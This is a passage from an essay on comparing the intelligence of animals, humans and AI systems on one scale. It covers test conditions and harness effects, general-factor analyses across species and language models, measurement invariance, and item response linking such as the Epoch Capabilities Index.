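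Results from other animals raise a different doubt about the battery. According to *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals*, researchers have since given all or part of it to ten more primate species and four parrot species. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) tested 18 macaques and baboons and were surprised to find the monkeys' results largely comparable to those of apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar finding for birds. Macphail's hypothesis would predict these similarities, but they would also appear if the tasks were too coarse to detect differences between species. In that case, the battery would have the same fault as the 2011 prototype on which people did not clearly beat Q-learning.

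### Ayumu and the effect of practice

Test conditions can also favour the ape. In *Working Memory of Numerals in Chimpanzees* (2007), Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa reported on Ayumu, a young chimpanzee at Kyoto University who had learned the order of the numerals 1 to 9. Five numerals appeared at random places on a touchscreen, and then white squares covered them. The subject had to touch the squares in ascending order of the hidden numerals. When the numerals were visible for 650 milliseconds, Ayumu and a group of university students both got about 80% of trials right. At 210 milliseconds, too short for the eyes to explore the screen, the students fell to about 40% while Ayumu stayed near 80%.

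Ayumu had done a great many trials of similar tasks, while the students were new to them. This made the result weak evidence that chimpanzees have a better memory of this type than humans, though many people took it as proof. In 2009, Alan Silberberg and David Kearns let two people practise until their accuracy matched Ayumu's. Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson trained two students who became substantially better than Ayumu (*Do Young Chimpanzees Have Extraordinary Working Memory?*, 2010).

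The studies included only two people each and one outstanding chimpanzee, so they can't show which species has the better memory. But they show that practice alone can produce a difference as large as the one in the original comparison. Testing an untrained chimpanzee wouldn't solve the problem, because a chimpanzee needs long training to understand the task, while a person can read the instructions. It is fairer to train the humans too, and compare the levels at which both stop improving.

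### What a harness does to a machine's score

A machine's test score depends on the prompt, the tools it may use, how long it may work, and what it remembers from one step to the next. The software that supplies the prompts, memory and tools is called the harness. On one day in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received two very different scores because of the harness.

The test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from the organisation that runs the test, gives Astra's best scores as 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with the other. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, a model carries forward only the notes it decides to write. The Provider Adapter harness lets the model keep its hidden reasoning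 between turns, and uses compaction, which condenses a long conversation so that the model can continue it. The two headline scores also come from different settings of reasoning effort, which controls roughly how much the model thinks before it acts, but the gap is there at every setting:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
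| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

ARC Prize has in effect carried out a small systematic variation. Astra's score depends strongly on reasoning effort with the Standard harness but hardly at all with the Provider Adapter. Even with no reasoning effort, Astra scores 34 points more with the Provider Adapter than at maximum effort with the Standard harness. So its lower scores can't mean that the games are too hard for it. They probably reflect difficulty working from its own notes.

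Whether that difficulty counts as part of the context or part of the ability depends on what the tester wants to know. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare different companies' models on equal terms, and believes a future AI with general intelligence should be able to solve the games with it. That belief resembles Colombo and Scarf's view that needing special arrangements is itself a shortfall in intelligence. But the Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing models with humans, because a person playing the games remembers what she was thinking a minute ago and doesn't have to restart each turn from written notes. The Provider Adapter also relies on features that OpenAI designed for managing long conversations, so it isn't a set of hints about the games.

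OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported in July that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored three times as high with retained reasoning and compaction switched on. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but Sol completed all six levels with these settings. OpenAI had an obvious interest in arguing that the settings should be used. ARC Prize now says it will publish both results for future models, clearly labelled, which is better than choosing one.

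When scores aren't labelled by harness, readers can easily compare scores from different harnesses by mistake. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The gap between the models appeared to be 92 points, but it was 55 when both used the Standard harness.

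Tools raise a similar problem. In a third harness, Astra could write and run its own programs, and it built maze solvers and planners for particular games. The roughly 500 members of the public who set ARC Prize's human baseline had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats Astra's results in this harness as the combined performance of the model and its tools. Testers can still put that combination on a common scale if they label it clearly. Time is harder to match. The human players attempted about nine games in a 90-minute session, roughly ten minutes each, and there is no agreement on how many words of machine reasoning equal ten minutes of human thought. Testers can at least report scores at several time limits for people and several levels of effort for machines.

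Training a language model on the test gives it an advantage like the one Ayumu got from practice, but it is harder to detect. The questions, or close copies of them, may have been among the billions of pages the model was trained on, and the tester often can't find out. New or unpublished items reduce the risk of rewarding memorised answers, but they don't remove the advantage of training on similar items, which the model's developer may have produced by the thousand. A tester can respond by letting people practise on similar items too, as the students did in the numeral task.

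Setting the context in Astra's favour also made the test too easy to measure Astra's full ability, because a score of 99.9% gives little more than a lower limit.

### Tests for more than one kind of subject

Some researchers have designed tests for several kinds of subject from the start. The Animal-AI Environment is a simulated three-dimensional arena where a player moves around walls, ramps and boxes to reach food. Its latest version, described by Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues in *The Animal-AI Environment* (*Behavior Research Methods*, 2025), has 900 tasks inspired by experiments on animals, such as going around a barrier or remembering food that has rolled out of sight. People and programs can play in the same arena, which removes many of the differences that arise when, say, one subject is tested with a mesh panel and another with a computer screen.

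In a 2022 study, Voudouris and other researchers compared 52 children aged six to ten with 30 AI systems from a 2019 competition. The two groups did about equally well on simple navigation. The children were clearly better at detours and at keeping track of hidden objects, and both groups did badly on tasks that required tools. A program that can steer to visible food can evidently use the controls and recognise the reward, so if it fails to find hidden food, the interface is probably not the cause. The poor results with tools are harder to interpret, because pushing objects around with a keyboard may be awkward for anyone. The children also had years of experience with real objects, which the programs lacked. The systems are now old, so the comparison is more useful as a model of how to test than as evidence about current AI.

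Object recognition is a simpler task to share among species. In a 2018 study, Rishi Rajalingham and colleagues showed 2,400 images to 1,472 people, five macaque monkeys and several of the best artificial neural networks of the time. Each image contained one of 24 objects, such as a bear or a table, against an unrelated background. After a brief view of the image, the subject chose which of two objects it contained. The networks and the primates tended to confuse the same objects. But the individual images that were difficult for the networks differed from those that were difficult for the primates, and simple changes to the networks didn't remove the mismatch. The monkeys' results for individual images were closer to the humans' than the networks' were.

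Comparing results on individual images matters because a common scale needs tasks to have nearly the same order of difficulty for every kind of subject. Two subjects may both get 80% of the images right but make their errors on different images. A different selection of images could then put either of them ahead, even if the rewards, controls and timing were perfectly fair.

### Telling a failure of ability from a failure of the test

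When a subject fails a test, the tester can use the following procedure, which combines Bitterman's and Thomas's methods with lessons from the later cases.

1. Find an easier task that the subject passes with the same signals, responses and rewards, or the same harness, and then increase only the mental demand. If the subject fails even the easiest task, the results say nothing about its ability.
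2. After a failure, return to the easier task. If the subject now fails that as well, look for tiredness, boredom or a software fault.
3. Change the contextual variables one at a time and repeat the hard task. For an animal, these include the reward, the apparatus and the experimenter. For a machine, they include the wording of the prompt, the memory, the tools and the time allowed.
4. Check successes as carefully as failures. Use new items, look at the first attempt separately, and allow for guessing and for earlier practice.
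5. Give the subjects on the other side of the comparison the same chances, including practice and a choice of set-up.
6. Put the failure down to ability only if it persists across conditions in which other subjects succeed. Otherwise, record the subject's best score as a lower limit, together with the conditions that produced it.

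## Checking whether there is one ability to measure

After a fair test on a dozen tasks, each subject has a dozen scores, which must be combined into one number for a common scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel object that nobody has a principled way to weight the scores. That matters much less if the scores rise and fall together, as they tend to in humans. Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that people who are good at one mental test are usually better than average at others, even when the tests have little in common.

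### Extracting a general factor

Suppose 500 people take four tests, and their scores have these correlations:

| | Vocabulary | Number series | Mazes | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Number series | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Mazes | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Recall | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 1 |

The simplest explanation is that one unobserved factor influences all four scores and nothing else connects them. Each test then has a loading, which is its correlation with the factor, and the correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings. Three correlations are enough to find the first loading. The square of vocabulary's loading is

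(0.56 × 0.48) / 0.42 = 0.64

because the loadings of the other two tests cancel. Vocabulary's loading is therefore 0.8, and dividing its correlations by 0.8 gives 0.7 for number series, 0.6 for mazes and 0.5 for recall.

This calculation used four of the six correlations, so the other two can test the explanation. Number series and recall should correlate at 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, and mazes and recall at 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. The table shows both values. If mazes and recall correlated at 0.60, one factor could not reproduce the table, and the analyst would have to add a second factor that those two tests share. Real correlations never match the predicted values exactly, so a computer finds the loadings that best fit all the correlations.

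Squaring a test's loading gives the share of that test's variance that the factor accounts for. The squares here average 0.435, so the factor accounts for about 44% of the variance, which is typical of human test batteries. Psychologists call such a factor the general factor, or g.

Many animal behaviour researchers use principal component analysis instead, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most. This method gives higher percentages because it also counts variance that belongs to only one test. For this table it gives 57%. Four unrelated tests would give 25%, since each test supplies a quarter of the total variance.

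Either way, the result describes how the people in the sample differ from one another. If everyone scored 20 points higher on every test, no correlation or loading would change. If everyone had the same high scores, there would be no general factor, because there would be no differences to correlate. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) therefore treats g as a feature of a population, not a measure of how general any one individual is. Finding a general factor among humans and another among chimpanzees would not show how far apart the two species are.

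### General factors within animal species

*General Intelligence in Another Primate* (Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues, 2009) reports how 22 cotton-top tamarins, a small species of monkey, did on 11 tasks, which included reaching around a transparent barrier, telling quantities apart and getting food out of a puzzle. All 11 tasks loaded positively on one factor, but the loadings were only 0.25 to 0.54. The average of their squares shows that the factor accounted for about 13% of the variance. When two tamarins were compared on a task, the one with the higher estimated position on the factor did better 64.5% of the time. Only 2.4% of 10,000 simulations with random scores gave a higher rate, so the factor is probably real but weak.

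Laboratory mice seem to have a stronger general factor. Flaim and Blaisdell (2024), in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, cite several experiments in which one factor accounted for 38 to 43% of the variance across five learning tasks. However, Amici, Barney and colleagues (2012), in *A Modular Mind?*, point out that the tasks in such mouse studies are basically all spatial. A mouse that is good at finding its way would do well on all of them.

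Flaim and Blaisdell themselves tested 22 pigeons aged 1 to 18. With a reaction-time task included, the scores formed two clusters and no general component. Without it, every measure loaded positively on a first principal component that explained 44 or 45% of the variance, depending on the stage of training. This is similar to the human figure, but the analysis used only four measures, two of them from the same memory task, and four unrelated measures would give 25%. The measure of associative learning loaded at only 0.25 or 0.16. Flaim and Blaisdell say that their sample was too small for a firm conclusion.

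The dog study is larger and more careful. Bognár, Turcsán and colleagues (2024), in *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition*, gave seven cognitive tasks to 129 dogs. After they removed measures that were unreliable or unrelated to the rest, the first factor explained 30% of the common variance. In a second round of testing with 72 of the dogs, the best-fitting model had a general factor above two narrower abilities, problem solving and learning. But a general factor above only two abilities amounts to the correlation between them, which was 0.47 in the first round.

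Results for chimpanzees give less support to the idea of a single ability. According to Amici and colleagues, Esther Herrmann's team found that no single factor could explain individual differences among chimpanzees on tasks like those in the Primate Cognition Test Battery. One factor covered the spatial tasks, another covered two physical and two social tasks, and the remaining tasks belonged to neither.

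Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, pooled 555 correlations between cognitive tasks in animals and found an average of about 0.19, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.29. They argue that principal component analysis and similar methods can give spurious results when researchers misapply them. Even correlations this weak can appear to show a general factor. If six tasks all correlate 0.19 with one another, the first principal component explains about 32% of the variance. That passes the 30% threshold for a general factor that *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice* gives as the usual one, although an animal's score on one task would be a very poor predictor of its score on another.

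### Unreliable tasks and spurious factors

An animal's score on a task partly reflects luck, mood and distraction, and this noise weakens correlations. The reliability of a test is the correlation between its results on two occasions. The correlation a tester observes between two tests is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

If two abilities correlate at 0.6 and the tests for them have reliabilities of 0.4 and 0.5, the test scores will correlate at only about 0.27. Some of the tamarins' tasks seemed to have low reliability, so their general factor may be stronger than it looked.

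*The repeatability of cognitive performance*, a meta-analysis of 44 studies on 25 species, considers whether an animal performs similarly when it repeats a task and when it does different tasks that supposedly measure the same ability. Pheasants failed the second check in a study by van Horik, Langley and colleagues (2018), *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks*. Thirty-one chicks learned whether green or blue marked a hidden mealworm, and later did the same with yellow and pink. Their scores on the two versions had a correlation of −0.07. If performance with one pair of colours doesn't predict performance with another, a correlation between colour learning and memory is hard to interpret.

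The pheasants took nine tasks, and the first factor explained no more variance than would be expected by chance. But when van Horik and colleagues analysed all 84 possible sets of six tasks, 14 gave a statistically significant factor, explaining 29 to 36% of the variance. Another laboratory that happened to choose one of those 14 sets might have reported general intelligence in pheasants. All 14 sets included both of the tasks that tested how well a bird could get at a worm, one by pecking through paper and the other by catching it as it moved. Birds that scored high on the factor tended to do worse at reaching around a transparent barrier, which is hard to reconcile with a general ability.

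Anything else that affects performance on many tasks can create a factor. An old, hungry or timid animal may do worse or better on all of them. Bognár and her colleagues removed the statistical effect of age, and the dogs' first factor still explained 28% of the common variance. Few of the other studies could separate ability from such influences as clearly.

### Differences between species

A general factor within a species doesn't imply one between species, or vice versa. Individual chimpanzees might be good at different things even if chimpanzees as a species beat macaques at everything. Evidence from comparisons between species is more relevant to the gap ratio, because the ratio compares different kinds of subject.

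Robert Deaner and his colleagues combined published experiments on 24 genera of primates and found that genera that did well in one domain tended to do well in others. Other researchers describe the strength of this pattern differently. Amici and her colleagues report that a single factor accounted for about 85% of the variance. Banerjee and colleagues report that the factor correctly predicted 85% of the comparisons between pairs, and they compare this with their own figure of 64.5% for tamarins. Banerjee's account is more likely to be right, because it treats the 85% and the 64.5% as the same kind of quantity. It is also a weaker claim, since guessing would correctly predict half of the comparisons.

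Simon Reader, Yfke Hager and Kevin Laland compared 62 primate species on social learning, innovation, tool use, deception and getting at hidden food. One factor explained over 65% of the variance and agreed with Deaner's factor. But a strong factor across species needn't come from a single ability. Life in large groups, for example, might favour both better coordination and better reasoning, so that species with one of these skills usually have the other even though the two are separate.

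Amici's team used results from 99 individual animals, rather than published averages, across seven species: chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas, orangutans, spider monkeys, capuchins and long-tailed macaques. The 17 tasks tested self-control, memory, tracking food as cups change places, and choosing the cloth or string that has food attached. Differences between species that held across all domains explained 17% of the variance. Differences that depended on the domain explained another 17%, and the remaining 66% was error. Spider monkeys were especially good with cloths and strings, and orangutans at self-control. The great apes did not outperform the monkeys overall.

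When the researchers replaced individual results with rankings of species averages, as earlier studies had done, general differences explained 24% of the variation and domain-specific ones 32%. Averaging removed much of the error but didn't make the general differences dominant. One weakness is that different people tested different species, and four of the six experimenters worked in only one domain. However, the domain-specific share was 13% in the three monkey species, which the same person tested.

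These species also cover a fairly narrow range. Adding adult humans, who would pass nearly all of the tasks, would probably make the general part much larger. But if the gap between a spider monkey and a chimpanzee depends this much on the domain, the gap between a chimpanzee and a human may too.

### General factors among language models

Language models that do well on one test also tend to do well on others, as the agreement between C-test ONE and the Epoch Capabilities Index suggests. In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests and found a strong general factor. Larger models scored higher on this factor, though with diminishing returns. A year earlier, Ryan Burnell and colleagues had analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, for reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling. Both studies predate today's leading models.

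A general factor among models may reflect how companies build them. If a company trains a small, a medium and a large model on the same text, the larger ones will do better at arithmetic, translation and law. Scores in the three subjects will then correlate strongly even if the models use separate mechanisms for each. Similarly, shoe size correlates with vocabulary among children of different ages because both increase as children get older. Models from different companies also learn from much of the same text, so a model trained on more of it improves in many subjects at once. Many publicly available models are modified copies of a few originals, so a sample of 591 models contains far fewer than 591 independent cases.

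A researcher could find out how much of the factor comes from scale by comparing models trained with the same amount of computing power. If the correlations mostly disappeared, the factor would be a good index of how much training a model had received, but poor evidence of one ability behind all the scores. Even if the correlations remained, the factor would describe differences between models, not how far any of them is above or below humans.

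### When the same test works differently

Suppose apes, humans and machines each have a strong general factor on the same tests. A tester still can't put them on one scale without measurement invariance, which means that each test relates to ability in the same way in every group. In the simplest model,

score = a + b × ability + error

where b is the number of points a subject gains for each extra unit of ability, and a is the score at zero ability. Both numbers have to be the same in every group. If b differs, a 10-point gap represents different amounts of ability in different groups. If only a differs, gaps within each group are still comparable, but a human and a machine with the same ability get different scores.

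Suppose people score 50 + 10 × ability on both a puzzle test and a route-planning test, while machines score 50 + 10 × ability on puzzles but 30 + 5 × ability on routes. One factor explains the scores within each group perfectly. A machine with an ability of 3 scores 80 on puzzles and 45 on routes. The human formula converts these scores to abilities of 3 and −0.5, so the machine is well above the average person on puzzles and below on routes. Even the figure of 3 depends on assuming that the puzzle test works the same way for machines as for people.

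The blogger Cremieux tried to test invariance with 26 visual pattern puzzles that a sample of people had already attempted. He gave Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024, the puzzles described in words fifty times. He couldn't fit a factor model to the results because the runs gave almost identical answers. As he suggests, this may be like testing the same person repeatedly. A proper analysis would need many different models.

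The study also compared which puzzles were hard for people and for Claude 3 Opus. Groups of people with different amounts of training found the same puzzles hard, but the puzzles Claude solved had almost no relation to the ones people solved. This was true even of people who received the puzzles in words, as Claude had, and their results still matched those of other people. Claude 3 Opus is an old model, and newer ones might show a more human pattern, but the result shows why we can't assume that a machine's total score means what it would mean for a person.

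Cremieux compares such a score to that of someone who has seen the answer key. The test then measures memory in one group and reasoning in another. When students first took a medical school admissions test, their scores correlated with intelligence and predicted their later grades. When they took it again, their scores correlated more with memory and no longer predicted grades.

Results for apes are slightly more encouraging. Cremieux describes a 2019 analysis by Kaufman, Reynolds and Kaufman of the Primate Cognition Test Battery, in which a standard model of human abilities roughly fitted the apes' scores. But a similar arrangement of factors doesn't imply that a and b each have the same value for apes as for humans. In addition, the humans in such comparisons are small children, whose abilities may be organised differently from those of adults.

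### Measuring the generality of one individual

Hernández-Orallo and his co-authors offer a way to measure generality without a population. They arrange tasks by difficulty, h, and plot one agent's success rate, ψ(h), at each level. The agent's capability, Ψ, is the area under this curve. To measure how far its successes are spread over the difficulty scale, they also weight each success rate by its difficulty:

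Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

M = ∫ h ψ(h) dh

spread = √(2M − Ψ²)

generality = 1 / spread

Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 4. One agent solves every task up to difficulty 2 and none above it. Its capability is 2 and M is also 2, so its spread is √(4 − 4) = 0 and its generality is infinite. Another agent solves half of the tasks at every level, perhaps because it knows two of four subjects perfectly and the others not at all. Its capability is also 2, but M is 4, so its spread is √(8 − 4) = 2 and its generality is 0.5.

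The researchers tested this measure with letter series from the C-test. Two simple programs built around arithmetic progressions had high capability but less generality than most of the 48 people, because they solved some difficult series and failed easy ones that followed a different kind of rule. In another experiment, 496 people tried to find the best routes through mazes. No single factor explained more than about 12% of the variance in the group, but some individuals were very general: they solved nearly all the easy mazes and failed the hard ones.

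Spearman had also suggested that g is weaker in abler groups. If individual generality were also lower in more capable agents, they would be harder to place on one scale. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues found no such decline. The correlation between capability and generality was 0.03 in the maze experiment and 0.36 among the people who did the letter series. But these samples provide no evidence about agents far more capable than humans.

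Generality matters for a common scale because it lets a tester predict results. If two agents are completely general, the more capable one solves every task that the other solves, and one number is enough to describe each. But this requires a single order of difficulty across all subjects and agents. Among 419 programs that classify flowers, changing the measure of difficulty changed which programs ranked as the most capable and the most general. A machine that fails tasks people find easy may be a specialist, or the tester may have used an order of difficulty that suits only people.

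### One dimension or many

Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI systems to combine superhuman ability in some domains with subhuman ability in others, a pattern they call "strange intelligence". They think this is much more likely than a machine that beats people at virtually everything, as long as machines and brains work differently. Some image classifiers, for example, are very accurate but make absurd mistakes when a picture is changed in ways no person would notice. They regard such a mistake as a blind spot, like human susceptibility to optical illusions, whereas on a linear view of intelligence it would place the system far below humans.

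*Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?* is a page in the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It accepts that intelligence has many sides, but argues that humans are far ahead of chimpanzees even though animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either, and that machines could get equally far ahead of humans.

Whether this reply works depends on the profiles. Suppose testers have measured three abilities, each on its own interval scale:

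| | Memory | Planning | Social learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ape | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Human | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Machine A | 9 | 8 | 2 |
| Machine B | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Machine C | 12 | 11 | 12 |

Machine A has the uneven profile that Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect. With equal weights, it averages 6.3 and the human averages 6. If social learning counts for half and the others for a quarter each, machine A averages 5.25 and scores lower than the human. Which of them is more intelligent depends on the weights, and the table gives no basis for choosing them.

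Machine B beats the human in every column, so it stays ahead with any positive weights. The reply is right to this extent, because a clear lead doesn't require a single underlying ability. But Machine B's gap ratio can range from 0.2, if only social learning counts, to 3, if only memory counts, so which gap is larger still depends on the weights.

For machine C, the gap ratios for the three abilities are 6, 1.25 and 1.2. The overall ratio is always an average of these, so it can't fall below 1.2. Someone can therefore show that the upper gap is larger without relying on a general factor, as long as it is larger in each ability. The units for memory and planning don't have to match, because changing a unit doesn't change an ability's gap ratio.

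This argument assumes that the overall score is a weighted sum, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel also consider formulas that give a low overall score to any system that is bad enough at something important. With such a formula, machine C would still outrank the human, but its gap ratio could fall below 1.2. The argument also assumes that humans are ahead of apes in every ability that counts, but the children who took the Primate Cognition Test Battery were not. If the ape equals or beats the human in an ability, the lower gap for that ability is zero or negative, and giving that ability enough weight can make the overall human–ape gap arbitrarily small.

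## Linking human and AI scores through shared test items

Exam boards often have to compare pupils who sat different papers. If some questions appear on both papers, the answers to those questions show which group was stronger, and therefore which paper was harder. Psychometricians call this linking. It is the most obvious way to put people and AI systems on one scale, because both can answer many of the same questions. The usual method comes from item response theory, which models the answer to each question instead of the total score.

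### The item response model

The model is the success curve with one extra number, a:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

θ is the subject's ability and b is the item's difficulty, in the same units. The slope, a, is the number of units of log-odds that one unit of ability is worth on that item, because the log-odds of success equal a(θ − b).

If an item has difficulty 1 and a slope of 1, subjects with abilities 0 and 2 have log-odds of success of −1 and +1, so they succeed 27% and 73% of the time. With a slope of 2, the log-odds are −2 and +2, and the success rates are 12% and 88%. With a slope of 0.5, the success rates are 38% and 62%. A steep item separates subjects near its difficulty well, but provides little information about the ability of anyone far above or below it.

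Nobody knows the abilities or the difficulties in advance, so a computer estimates them together. It starts with guesses, calculates how probable the observed answers would be, and adjusts all the numbers until that probability is as high as possible. Items come out as hard if able subjects fail them, and subjects come out as able if they pass hard items. Although these estimates depend on each other, the computer can work them out because there are far more answers than unknowns. If 200 subjects take 50 items, there are 10,000 answers for estimating 200 abilities, 50 difficulties and 50 slopes.

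Test answers don't determine the scale's zero or unit. The model's predictions stay the same if we add 10 to every ability and difficulty, or if we double them all and halve the slopes. The analyst therefore has to choose the zero and the unit by convention, but this choice doesn't change the gap ratio.

### How shared items connect two groups

For a simple example of linking, suppose that all the people in a study have the same ability, all the machines have the same ability, and every slope is 1. The groups share only item B.

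| | Item A | Item B | Item C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 88% | 50% | not given |
| Machines | not given | 73% | 27% |

If we set the people's ability at 0, B has a difficulty of 0 because they pass it half the time, and A has a difficulty of −2 because they pass it 88% of the time. The machines' log-odds of passing B are +1, so their ability is 1. Their log-odds of passing C are −1, so C has a difficulty of 2. The model predicts that people would pass C about 12% of the time, although none of them has tried it.

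The machines' position depends entirely on B. If B was in their training data and was therefore two units easier for them than for people, their true ability is −1, which is below the people's. Testers therefore use many shared items and check that each gives about the same distance between the groups. Shared test-takers can also connect two tests, because a person's ability stays the same from one test to the other.

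### The Rasch model and Lord's objection

In 1960 the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published a version of the model in which every item has the same slope. The difference between two subjects' log-odds of a correct answer is then the same on every item. Rasch's followers regard this as a requirement of measurement, because they think a comparison between two people shouldn't depend on which questions the tester asked.

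When items have unequal slopes, a subject's estimated ability depends on which questions it gets right. Jo and Wilson (2026) point out in *Position* that two AI models with the same accuracy can then receive different ability estimates. Suppose two items both have difficulty 0, but one has a slope of 2 and the other 0.5. An AI model that passes only the steep item gets an estimated ability of about 0.86, and one that passes only the shallow item gets about −0.86, whereas the Rasch model would give both the same estimate.

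The claim that Rasch abilities form an interval scale has support from conjoint measurement, provided that the slopes really are equal and one accepts the additive form. Without equal slopes the claim is much weaker. In 1975, Frederic Lord, one of the founders of item response theory, pointed out that the ability scale can be transformed in any way that keeps the order, as long as the curves are transformed with it. For example, replace each ability θ with A = exp(θ) and each difficulty b with B = exp(b). The curve becomes

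P(success) = Aᵃ / (Aᵃ + Bᵃ)

Every predicted success rate is the same as before, so no set of answers could be evidence for one scale over the other. Gaps that were equal are now unequal, as they were in the multiplicative form of conjoint measurement. The original scale is special only because its curves are logistic, a shape psychometricians chose largely for convenience.

We can still prefer one scale to another because it is simpler. If the curves are about equally steep at every difficulty on the logistic scale, then changing to exp(θ) makes the curves for hard items much wider than those for easy ones. The logistic scale is simpler in this case because a curve's width doesn't depend on its position. That is a reason to adopt it as a convention, but it isn't evidence that equal distances on the scale are equal amounts of ability.

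### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI applies this method to AI systems. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* reports that benchmarks, the standard tests for AI, tend to saturate within one to three years. A model from 2023 and one from 2026 may therefore have no informative test in common. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) connected such models through the many other models whose tests overlap. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, their work led to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 41 benchmarks.

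The index treats a whole benchmark as one item and a model's score on it as a success rate. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. Epoch AI estimates all three together from the benchmark scores alone, without using release dates or computing power. It then sets the scale's zero and unit by placing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.

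The slopes differ a lot between benchmarks. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model needs about 35 more points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI. The 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 correspond to 1.6 units of log-odds on WeirdML and 4.2 on ARC-AGI. The slope doesn't affect the ratio of two gaps on the same benchmark, because it cancels when one is divided by the other.

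One can therefore calculate a ratio like the gap ratio by replacing the ape with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the human with GPT-5 and the superintelligence with a later model. Epoch AI has published two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 166 and 167. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives 166. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The last column of the table shows the same ratio with each score x converted to 10^(x/20).

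| Later model | ECI | Later gap ÷ earlier gap, in ECI points | The same after 10^(x/20) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 0.80 | 5.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 167 | 0.85 | 6.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 1.20 | 16.5 |

With Astra at 167, the later gap is smaller than the earlier one in ECI points but nearly seven times as large after the transformation. Both scales predict the same benchmark scores, provided the curves change too.

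Epoch AI calls the ECI scale linear, meaning that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. But it adds that other things people care about may not increase linearly with ECI. When the index was launched, a 5-point rise corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon, which measures the length of the tasks a system can complete. The transformation in the table doubles a score about every 6 points, so it gives results close to those from measuring ability in hours of work.

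Researchers have already begun to divide one ECI distance by another. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, found that the median academic paper evaluating language models tested models 10.45 points below the best one available. They call this gap about 1.3 times as large as the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Their finding that papers test outdated models depends only on the order of the scores, but the factor of 1.3 is meaningful only if ECI points are equal units across the scale. The factor also depends on the edition of the index. They put Opus 4.5 at 149.9, while Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5* now lists it at 152. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score had stayed the same, the factor would fall to about 1.04.

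### Where people fall on the index

Epoch AI's index has no human scores. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added some in *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone*, using published human results on the same benchmarks. The lab's follow-up, *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), includes nine human tiers, from the average human to committees of domain experts.

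A single scale worked badly because no single order of difficulty fits both people and models. Most people get nearly everything right on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and do little better than chance on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, while many models show the opposite pattern. For the one-dimensional version, the researchers left out eight benchmarks that people find easy. This makes the curves fit better, but the scale can't place people fairly because it excludes the tests they do best on.

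The researchers then fitted a model with four abilities, which predicted left-out scores much better than the single index did. At the end of August 2026, the best AI models were above every human tier in scientific knowledge and reasoning. For example, on WMDP Chemistry, a test of knowledge relevant to chemical weapons, the experts scored 43% and the best model scored 81%. The researchers think such results reflect breadth of recall more than skill at doing science. On abstract puzzles, the best models had probably passed the average human but not the experts.

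The data have a serious weakness. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and people without special training have mostly taken the easy benchmarks while experts have taken the hard ones. The human tiers therefore share few tests even with one another. Without further assumptions, the computer found several incompatible solutions, so the researchers added the assumptions that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that each new release in a family of AI models tends to improve on the last. Neither assumption determines how large the gaps between people are.

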